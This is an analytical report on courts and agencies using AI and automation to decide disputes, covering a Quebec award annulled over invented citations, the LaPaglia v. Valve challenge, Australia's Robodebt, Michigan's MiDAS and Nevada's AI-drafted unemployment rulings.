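Judge Martin Sheehan rejected the argument about the deadline. A Quebec court cannot annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even if that law is a mandatory rule of public policy. It intervenes on this ground only if the result of the award is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. An award can be "surprising, or even legally tenuous" and still stand. The result here was not unusual, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a builder 120 days to give notice of a claim.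 The parties' submissions also cited another arbitrator who had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. Two care homes with identical facts could therefore get opposite results, and neither award would be open to correction.

### Why delegating the decision was different

Quebec law lets a court annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the procedure the parties agreed on. The health authority pointed out that the law does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed but thought that did not settle the matter. People who choose an arbitrator for his expertise and integrity are entitled to a decision by that person. The arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, a duty meant to ensure that the award reflects only his opinion.

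Sheehan then examined the authorities in the award. The arbitrator had cited a 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand that nobody could find, as well as three court decisions and an arbitral award that did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. These five were the only authorities he had used to support his own reasoning. The others came from his summaries of the parties' arguments.

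The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan did not think he needed any, because a civil court decides on the balance of probabilities. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

False citations may not mean that the arbitrator delegated the decision. They show that he did not look up his sources, but he could have decided the case himself and then asked a chatbot for support. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted an earlier judgment in which the Court of Appeal observed that people with a judicial role often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who lets software write the justification loses that chance to catch a mistake.

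This argument is persuasive, and it counts against the AI Arbitrator, where software writes the justification in every case. The parties' consent removes the legal objection, but an arbitrator who edits a finished draft may still miss a problem he would have found by writing it himself. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, seems to share the concern. In a guideline quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, it advises arbitrators to avoid giving AI tools tasks such as legal analysis if this could influence their decisions.

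Other parts of the judgment are weaker. Sheehan wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic toward a predetermined result, a description that fits rule-based automation better than a language model. He also wrote that an AI tool adds what users enter to its database and may disclose it to others, but whether a tool does either depends on the product. Neither point affects the outcome, which is based on the five authorities.

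Sheehan kept the ruling narrow. Arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants and help with translation, and an award is not invalid just because it contains a wrong reference or because AI helped with the wording. For an award to be invalid, the breach must be significant, and the court must consider how it affected the award. He also distinguished Federal Court decisions that had upheld immrigation rulings by officers who used Chinook, a government tool built on Microsoft Excel. In those cases, the evidence showed that the officer had made the decision, and the government said that Chinook displayed information and did not use AI.

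Osman won a new arbitration, so the claim would still not go before a judge. The next arbitrator could look up the real case law and dismiss the claim for the same reason. Sheehan acknowledged that a sound result might survive a similar breach in an appeal or judicial review, where a court can examine whether the decision was right or reasonable.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the Quebec decision the first publicly reported case of its kind. Courts elsewhere could follow it. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground the court relied on closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and one in the United Nations model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted.

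### A $3,266.72 claim against Valve

The American case that raised the same issue ended without resolving it. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's platform. In October 2023, he began an arbitration at the American Arbitration Association, claiming that Valve's breaches of antitrust and consumer law had cost him an estimated $3,266.72 in higher prices. The arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

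LaPaglia asked a federal court to throw out the award. He objected to the joint hearing and the exclusion of evidence, and he accused the arbitrator of having "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an account by the technology arbitration center SVAMC, describes his evidence. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays. He had mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing and that he wanted to finish before a trip. The award also contained statements about the games industry that, according to LaPaglia, were not in the record.

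This evidence is much weaker than the proof in Quebec. A person can write 29 pages in 15 days, and an arbitrator who adds facts from outside the record may simply know something about video games. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's answer that AI had probably written the award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, gives this as one reason to doubt the claim. A chatbot cannot reliably recognize machine-written text and may mistake a careful human award for it.

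In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation*, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without weighing the evidence. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts power over such petitions, so LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or more than $75,000 at stake between citizens of different states. His antitrust claims were federal, but since a 2022 Supreme Court decision, judges may not base jurisdiction over such a petition on the underlying dispute. The award he was challenging was for zero dollars, and even if the court had counted his claim at triple damages, or $9,800.16, he would have needed about $65,200 in legal fees to reach the threshold.

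The award stands, and Valve told the federal court that a Washington state court had confirmed it in June 2025. LaPaglia's failure also shows how a challenge over a small claim can go unheard. State courts can hear these challenges, but a consumer has to know that, and the company may file there first, as Valve did in Washington six weeks before LaPaglia filed in California.

The Supreme Court has since opened one route back to federal court. *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (Feliu, 2026) describes the decision, *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, which lets a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration later confirm or overturn the award. This would help a consumer who sues first and is then sent to arbitration, but not someone who, like LaPaglia, files a new case after losing in arbitration.

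Valve has since turned away from arbitration. *Valve's Pivot On Gamer Arbitrations Gives Wash. Judge Pause* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in May 2026 to stop hundreds of gamers from arbitrating consumer claims, arguing that its updated terms send such disputes to court. Companies can therefore use their terms to move disputes into court as well as out of it.

### Errors that a court will not see

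Courts review awards narrowly because the parties agreed to a final decision. If a judge could rehear every case, arbitration would only add a stage before trial. The Supreme Court of Canada has also objected that courts treat arbitration as an inferior form of justice when they check whether arbitrators applied the law correctly.

To overturn an award in the United States, a party must generally show that the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers. The federal appeals court for the western states also allows challenges to awards that are "completely irrational" or show manifest disregard of the law. Few challenges succeed. In April 2026, that court upheld an award even though the arbitrators had failed to ensure that the proceeding was recorded and had allegedly kept interrupting the claimant (California Courts (2026), in *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding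 Doesn't Invalidate Arbitrators' Award*). Weeks later, it let stand Tesla's arbitration win against a former employee who had alleged racial discrimination (Berg (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration*).

Courts review even the decisions of British Columbia's online tribunal more closely than they review Quebec arbitration awards. If a Quebec arbitrator had ruled that an inflatable hot tub was patio furniture, a court would have had to let the mistake stand.

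An AI error in the facts would usually stand for the same reason. If a draft award states that the electricity customer moved out in June, and the arbitrator signs it without opening her lease, the award is wrong, but that is not a ground for annulment. She would have to prove that the arbitrator handed the decision to the AI, and she has no access to his notes, prompts or drafts. Sheehan treated the secrecy of deliberations as a reason not to delegate, but it also makes delegation hard to detect.

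She would also have to find her proof quickly. Quebec allows three months from receipt of the award to seek annulment, and the American statute sets the same period for giving notice of a challenge. ARIHQ and Osman, which both had lawyers, used nearly all of that time. They filed in early November 2025 against an award dated August 8.

The Quebec award failed because it contained mistakes that anyone with a legal database could find. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious signs. Better software makes detection harder, because a tool that cites only real cases doesn't leave the kind of evidence that exposed the Quebec arbitrator. It also gives a busy arbitrator more reason to trust the draft. Such a tool may make fewer mistakes, so parties could be better off on average, but those harmed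 by a mistake would find it harder to prove how it happened.

American courts might not follow Sheehan even if a party proved that an award contained false citations. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to set aside an award under the federal statute, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. An award supported only by five invented citations would make a stronger case that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by letting something else make the decision.

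An award is even harder to challenge if the parties agreed to the use of AI. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's note on the AI Arbitrator, warns that a losing party might still claim that the arbitrator exceeded his powers by using the tool. But the Quebec award was annulled because the parties had not agreed to what the arbitrator did. Arbitration Matters concludes that parties who authorize AI to make decisions will have very little room to seek annulment. A single clause in a consumer's contract could therefore authorize the AI and remove the consumer's best argument against its award.

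### What the parties get to read

Defenders of the AI Arbitrator argue that it can make arbitration more transparent. In an ordinary documents-only case, the parties send in their papers and see nothing more until the award arrives. If the arbitrator misunderstood an exhibit, they find out too late to correct the mistake. With the AI Arbitrator, they see the software's account of their case and can correct it before anyone decides the dispute. Quinn Emanuel considers the process "perhaps even more transparent than typical AAA arbitration".

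This improves a party's chance to be heard. The electricity customer might read a summary that gives her old address for April to June, notice that it ignores the lease, and say so. Judges with crowded debt dockets and human arbitrators rarely offer her such a chance. Disclosure also avoids the secrecy of the Quebec case, since everyone knows that AI is involved and which arbitrator is responsible.

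But the parties do not see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its proposed award. They can correct a statement such as "she moved out in June" but not a conclusion that her lease is unconvincing or that a clause in the contract makes her liable anyway. They also cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the whole draft or signed it after five minutes, because they would receive the same kind of document either way. The summaries go only to the two parties, so they add nothing to the public record.

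Correcting a summary also takes some skill. A construction company's lawyer will notice if the AI leaves out a defense, but a customer without a lawyer may approve an accurate summary of an argument she made badly. Her approval could make it harder for her to complain that nobody understood her.

The association could show both sides the proposed award and give them a week to comment. This would use up some of the time the tool saves, and the losing side would use the week to reargue its case. But the parties would catch many errors while they could still be fixed. ARIHQ's lawyers could have looked up five citations in an afternoon, before the award became final. The electricity customer would probably not check any citations, but she would notice if the draft gave the wrong apartment as her home in May.

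## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

An arbitrator needs the parties' agreement to decide a dispute, but a government agency can decide without a person's agreement that she owes it money. Agencies in Australia and Michigan already made such decisions about benefits before automating the process, so automation did not take these disputes away from judges. Both governments used rule-based automation, not modern AI. Automation let the agencies make far more decisions than before, and it left the people they accused to prove the decisions wrong.

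### How averaging created a debt

Australians on certain benefits must report their earnings every fortnight because their payment depends on that fortnight's income. Centrelink, which pays the benefits, can compare these reports with what employers tell the tax office. A compliance officer used to review the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and her employer for more information, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who led the country's main tribunal for appeals against government decisions. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog's extracts from the later public inquiry, puts the number of manual reviews at about 20,000 a year.

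In July 2015, the government began to replace these reviews with an automated system that became known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system used tax records to find a person's income over a longer period, divided that income evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

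Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on a benefit with no other income. She reports all of this correctly. Suppose also that the benefit rules ignore the first A$150 of income and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
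| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | The full amount |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

Averaging her A$26,000 over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on the benefit. The system subtracts the A$150 allowance, halves the remaining A$850 and calculates that she was overpaid A$425 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. According to Kyrou, the department in charge also assumed that an overpayment was the recipient's fault and added a 10 percent recovery fee, which would bring her debt to A$6,077.50.

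Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for people who have casual or seasonal work or are employed for only part of the year. People who work only part of the year are also the most likely to need a benefit for the rest of it. The law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and Kyrou says the law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

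### The reversed burden of proof

Normally, whoever claims that a debt exists has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter telling her to confirm or update her income by a deadline. If she did not reply or sent too little evidence, the system treated her averaged income as her real income and sent a second letter demanding the money.

The woman in the example would need payslips or bank statements showing when her job ended. The reviews sometimes covered periods several years earlier, and many people had great difficulty finding such records or getting a statement from a former employer. The department had legal powers to ask employers directly, but under Robodebt its officers stopped using them, which shifted the work to people who were less able to do it.

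The New Daily's *Centrelink plans 1.6 million robo-debt reviews* (2019) reports the department's admission that 60 percent of those it targeted either refused to talk to Centrelink or dropped out partway. Some probably knew they owed money. Others may have missed the letter or been unable to find a payslip from 2012, but the system produced the same result for all of them. The department then deducted money from later benefits, took tax refunds and used private debt collectors.

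Recipients have a duty to report their income correctly, and some had received too much. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the later class action, about 202,000 did not qualify for a payment under its first settlement, mostly because officials had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. The scheme's comparison of tax records with benefit records was therefore a sensible way to decide whom to ask, but a discrepancy in annual income could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

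### The cost and the findings

The government used averaging to assert unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe something once officials recalculated their debts properly, but the government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based only on averaging.

The Australian government promised to refund the money, and in 2021 it settled the class action for a further A$112 million, including legal costs. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

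A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), provided more evidence, and its main findings appear in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and officials told ministers in early 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to the Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

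The commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Yet the scheme continued for almost three more years, and most of the reviews took place in that period. The software did what officials had designed it to do, and they kept using it after they had good reason to stop.

The commission also made public thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen when they settled. Two claimants tried to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the settlement in June 2026. Most people who qualify can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000 and an individual assessment, which may result in a larger payment. The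 last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

People had to register for the second settlement, but not for the first. One objector told the court that many vulnerable people would not realize they had to register. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants registered, far fewer than the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some will have decided that the money was not worth the trouble, but a remedy that people must ask for is likely to miss many of those who did not answer the original letters.

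### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

On paper, Australians had better appeal rights than people with small claims in British Columbia now have. They could ask the department to review its own decision and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was free for benefit cases. The tribunal could consider new evidence, decide the facts afresh and cancel the debt. Anyone who lost could ask for a second hearing at a higher tier of the tribunal.

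Very few people used these rights. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018), a political party's summary of figures given to the Senate, reports 450 first appeals to the tribunal between July 2016 and March 2018. The tribunal had decided 416 of them and set the debt aside in 141, or 34 percent. In SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, a department spokeswoman replied that these were less than 0.1 percent of the reviews that ended with a debt.

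Her reply was misleading, because nearly all of the other debts had never been examined by a tribunal. Her reply also implies that there were more than 141,000 of them, so fewer than 1 in 300 led to an appeal. The 34 percent cannot simply be applied to the rest, since people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. But the small number of appeals was not evidence that the other debts were correct.

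The average unlawful debt was about A$4,100, large enough to be worth disputing. Fear may have discouraged some people from doing so. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), Alan Tudge, then the minister in charge of Centrelink, warned on national television in December 2016 that people with debts might end up in prison. Many of the people affected were also poorly equipped to understand the basis of a debt, let alone dispute it.

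People who appealed often won on the central point. Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The tribunal held these hearings in private, usually with only the recipient present. It did not publish the decisions, so someone who received a debt letter in 2018 could not find out that tribunal members had already rejected the same calculation many times.

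One of these decisions came from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. In March 2017, he asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written arguments did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department kept using averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling when it heard later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read Carney's ruling.

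If the department had appealed, the question would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. A May 2018 recommendation against challenging another ruling gave this as a reason: a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme.

Losing in private also cost the department little money. Writing off an average debt in each of the 431 cases would have cost it about A$1.8 million, a thousandth of the total it was claiming. The department justified carrying on by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. This was true, but Murphy answered that if the department disagreed with the tribunal, it could have appealed and let a court settle the question.

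A court eventually did so. In November 2019, in a test case brought by a recipient named Amato, the government agreed to a Federal Court declaration that her debt was invalid. Lawyers had filed the class action eight days earlier. The class action gave hundreds of thousands of people a remedy without individual appeals. Arbitration clauses block many American consumers from using this kind of lawsuit.

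### How Michigan inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and automated accusations of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $50 million, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It also searched old claims, some from 2007.

According to the claimants, whose account a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods, which resembled Robodebt's, spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including weeks when she truthfully reported no income.

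The agency then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire about the discrepancy and gave her ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she did not reply, or if the system classed her answer as unsatisfactory, it issued a finding of fraud. She had 30 days to appeal, but she could miss that deadline if she had not seen the notice of the finding either. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so an error of $1,000 could become a demand for $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect it from her wages and tax refunds.

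Fraud requires intent, which a conflict between two records does not establish. An employer may have entered the wrong dates, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question. Australians had to prove what they had earned, which was at least a matter of records, but claimants in Michigan had to show that they had not meant to deceive anyone, often without knowing why the agency suspected them.

### The 93 percent error rate

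Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) say that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and had an error rate of 93 percent. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged the 93 percent rate only for findings that no human had reviewed. When claimants settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking others.

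The same report quotes a prediction that more than 35,000 people would be entitled to have their findings reversed. If the first 20,000 came mainly from the fully automated cases, as the 93 percent figure suggests, thousands of the remaining errors must have come from cases with some human involvement. That involvement may have reduced the error rate, but many people were evidently still falsely accused.

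Under the 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review old findings and reverse those that were wrong. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a separate lawsuit for compensation, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which claimants filed in 2015 over wages, tax refunds and other assets that the agency had seized without due process. The state fought the lawsuit for seven years. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state's Supreme Court ruled in the summer of 2022 that the claimants could be compensated. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later.

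Many of the people accused could not share in this money. According to the AI Incident Database, it was limited to people whom the system accused between October 2013 and August 2015 and whose property the agency seized on or after March 9, 2015. Michigan law generally gives people six months to give notice of such a claim against the state, and the claimants had sued in September 2015. Someone whose wages the agency took in 2014 would have needed to realize quickly that she had a constitutional claim, possibly before she understood why the money was missing.

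### Scale and correction

The figures in the government's response add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of Robodebt, or roughly 13 times as many a year as under the manual system. In 2019, the department planned another 1.6 million over three years. The number of people able to challenge a decision did not grow nearly as fast, because each challenge still needed someone to read a letter, find old records and attend a hearing.

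Automation was only one cause. Officials could use averaging without it, and the department had sometimes done so before 2015. But an official who telephoned an employer would often have learned that the job ended in June. Automation removed that step and repeated the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

The averaged debts shared the same flaw, so Carney's ruling could have exposed nearly all of them in March 2017. It did not, because nobody outside the department could read it and the department did not have to apply it to anyone else. Generative AI, which Nevada has tried in unemployment appeals, makes less uniform errors that could be harder to correct even with published rulings. A legal right to human review, such as European law provides for some automated decisions, would have helped few Robodebt recipients if they had to request it themselves.

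### What each government changed

Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Several of its new powers respond directly to Robodebt:

| Failure under Robodebt | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings against averaging stayed unpublished | The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications | Its president decides which decisions qualify |
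| The department ignored an invitation to a hearing | The tribunal can compel an agency to take part | The agency is still normally absent from the first hearing |
| Each ruling affected only one person | A senior panel can issue guidance that most members must consider in similar cases | An agency can offer to settle before the panel rules |
| Nobody had to report a pattern of errors | The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems | A report does not cancel anyone's debt |

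Kyrou is confident that these measures together would prevent another Robodebt, and he thinks the new tribunal would have acted by March 2017. His view seems plausible for an error that hundreds of people appeal. The measures would help much less with an error that few people notice, because the tribunal learns of problems mainly through appeals.

An agency may also resist a published ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes an August 2024 decision by the old tribunal about income apportionment, another method of dividing earnings between periods. The decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating past debts. Two months later, the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. This time it stated its position publicly, so critics could challenge it.

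According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, people must still go through an internal review before they can go to the tribunal, and the law sets no deadline for that review. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, does not publish how many people apply for internal review or how many succeed. The tribunal changed 49 percent of the social security payment decisions that reached its first tier in 2023/2024, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The rise may partly reflect rulings on income apportionment, but it also suggests that internal reviews were missing many errors.

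The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would give people a clear path to review and require rules and algorithms to be published so that independent experts could examine them. The government promised such a framework in November 2023. For averaged debts, the most direct protection is the court's 2021 declaration that a debt is invalid if the agency relied only on tax data and had no other evidence that the person's income was steady. The declaration puts the burden of proof back on the agency and protects people who never reply to a letter.

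Michigan made a similar change in a law passed in late 2016. The unemployment agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally. Later legislation also reduced the penalties. A claimant does not have to request the employee's review, so it could protect her even if the questionnaire goes to an account she no longer opens. But employees had apparently taken part in thousands of the earlier false findings, and the new rule will help only if they have enough time and information to disagree with the computer's result.

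## AI-drafted rulings on unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's unemployment agency, like Michigan's, is supposed to have a person check automated results, but it plans to use generative AI at a later stage, after someone has appealed a benefits decision. A Google-run tool would read the hearing record and draft the ruling, and the official who held the hearing would check and sign it. The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that the agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), planned to start within weeks.

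### From the hearing to a signed ruling

Suppose a hotel housekeeper applies for unemployment benefits. The hotel says she quit. She says her supervisor stopped giving her shifts, and she has a text message from him that supports her. The agency believes the hotel and denies her benefits.

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 612* (2026), the state's unemployment law, requires the agency to send the claimant written reasons. She then has 11 days to appeal, or longer if she has a good excuse. A single salaried referee hears the appeal and must "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues", so the claimant does not have to know which questions a lawyer would ask. British Columbia's tribunal is not required to investigate as fully.

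At present, the referee listens to both sides, reviews the evidence and issues a written decision within 30 days. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the new tool would read the transcript and exhibits after the hearing, find law and past cases that seem to apply, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant passages in a database before it writes. The database contains Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals.

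The referee then checks the draft and either signs or revises it. DETR says two state workers will take part in the process. If the referee disagrees with the recommendation, the agency investigates the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because a referee who rewrites the draft has more work to do and sets off an inquiry by her employer.

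The agency also has a stake in these appeals. Its administrator appoints the referees and is formally the opposing party in every appeal. The law calls for impartial referees and bars them from cases where they have an interest, but the agency, as one side of the dispute, would also choose and adjust the software that drafts the ruling. This is a good reason for someone outside the agency to test the drafts, though it does not show that they favor the agency.

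None of this requires the housekeeper's consent. State senator Dina Neal objected that Nevada was "contracting a Nevada citizen's rights without their consent, without their knowledge". Human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, that claimants cannot opt out and may not learn that the agency used AI.

Notice would probably help her more than a consent form. She would almost certainly sign any form the agency gave her, because she needs the money and has nowhere else to claim it. If she saw the draft before the referee signed it, she could point out that it left out the text message. Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator can correct the summaries of their case, but DETR has described no similar step for claimants.

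### The backlog went away first

During the pandemic, Nevada received about 200,000 unemployment claims a week instead of the usual 20,000, and by 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. DETR began working with Google that September.

*Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, in The Nevada Independent, reported that the number of pending appeals had fallen to just over 10,000 by the summer of 2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. State officials approved the contract with Google that August. A month later, DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 appeals remained. The agency had therefore cleared at least 35,000 appeals before the tool's planned launch.

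Later accounts made the software look more useful. In May 2025, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* described the tool as if it were already in use and reported that it had made the process four times faster. Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), said that the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". DETR's entry for an award that year, *Transforming Public Service*, claimed a "successful implementation" and a cut of up to 75 percent in decision time, which is the same fourfold improvement.

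Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals, and Sewell said teaching it to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The 2025 figures may come from tests or a limited trial, but they are unlikely to reflect routine use. The award entry also says the project exceeded timeliness benchmarks set by the Department of Justice. The Department of Labor oversees state unemployment programs, so the entry probably names the wrong department.

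It is unclear whether DETR has started using the tool since then. Driscoll wrote that DETR "has rolled out" the tool, but gave no start date or example of a ruling. DETR does not appear to have announced a launch or published any results.

The project's total price is $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that by March 2026. If the tool saved two hours per appeal and a referee's time cost $60 an hour, the agency would need to process about 21,700 appeals to recover the full price. That is about half of the old backlog, but now that the backlog is gone, processing that many appeals could take much longer.

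Stanfield offered a better reason to continue, which is that Nevada should be ready for the next emergency. An agency can test software more carefully in a quiet year than during a crisis, and unemployed people can lose their homes or cars during long delays. But in a crisis, referees would have the least time to check drafts, and an official with 40,000 appeals waiting is under much more pressure to sign than one with a few hundred.

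### Five minutes, plus the time to check

Officials have given several estimates of how long a ruling takes:

| When | Writing a ruling without AI | AI draft | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Three hours on average | Five minutes | Not stated |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | Two minutes | Three to five minutes |
| March 2026 | Ten minutes to several hours | Five minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

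According to the 2026 figures, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes with AI, far less than the three hours some rulings used to take. However, a simple ruling that a referee could write in ten minutes would take longer with the tool. DETR could avoid this by using the tool only for complicated appeals, but mistakes are hardest to notice in those.

The estimated time for human review was three to five minutes in 2025 and at least ten in 2026. Perhaps testing showed that checking a draft properly takes longer than the agency expected. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, had predicted this problem in 2024. She told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only "if the review is very cursory".

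The hearing also takes as long as before. If a referee spends one hour on a hearing and three on the ruling, the case takes four hours. If the ruling takes 35 minutes instead, the case takes an hour and 35 minutes, so the referee can handle about two and a half times as many cases. That would be valuable in another emergency, but it is a much smaller gain than comparing five minutes with three hours suggests.

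In another column, The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, IT manager David Colborne argued that the real obstacle is the rules themselves. During the pandemic, New Jersey's labor commissioner brought a box containing 7,119 pages of federal unemployment regulations to a hearing, and each state adds its own rules. Colborne expects AI to apply these rules faster without improving the results for claimants. He is probably right that simpler rules would help more, but complicated rules are also a reason to want good search software. Stanfield says the tool can find a law a referee has never come across.

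### What 90 percent accuracy means

DETR's contract with Google requires a success rate of 90 percent, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten rulings to be correct. The agency wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher.

In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell says the agency has fixed both faults. A referee who knows the law may recognize a wrong citation in the draft, but missing evidence is harder to notice. If the tool overlooked the supervisor's text message, the housekeeper would get a ruling that she left without good cause, and nothing in the ruling would look wrong.

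Someone also has to keep the law in the database current for as long as the agency uses the tool. In 2025, for example, the legislature amended the rules on taking these cases to court, so a tool with an older copy of the law could describe the procedure incorrectly.

The reliability of the 90 percent figure depends on how the agency tests the drafts. If workers read the AI's ruling before deciding whether it is correct, its confident wording may persuade them and inflate the measured accuracy. Testing on old appeals could also inflate it, because the database contains earlier cases. Unless the agency removes the case it is testing, the tool might find the original decision and copy it.

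A small number of tests also leaves the tool's accuracy uncertain. DETR had run "dozens" before it signed the contract, according to Gizmodo. If the tool got 45 of 50 test cases right, for example, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. DETR has since tested it for much longer but has not published how many cases it used.

Outside evidence on accuracy is old. Researchers at Yale and Stanford tested several commercial legal research tools that, like Nevada's, used retrieval-augmented generation. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that the tools gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time and incomplete ones 18 to 63 percent of the time. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to what Nevada could use today. Driscoll relied on similar research when he suggested that the real error rate of Nevada's tool was well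 above 10 percent, so his point is weaker too.

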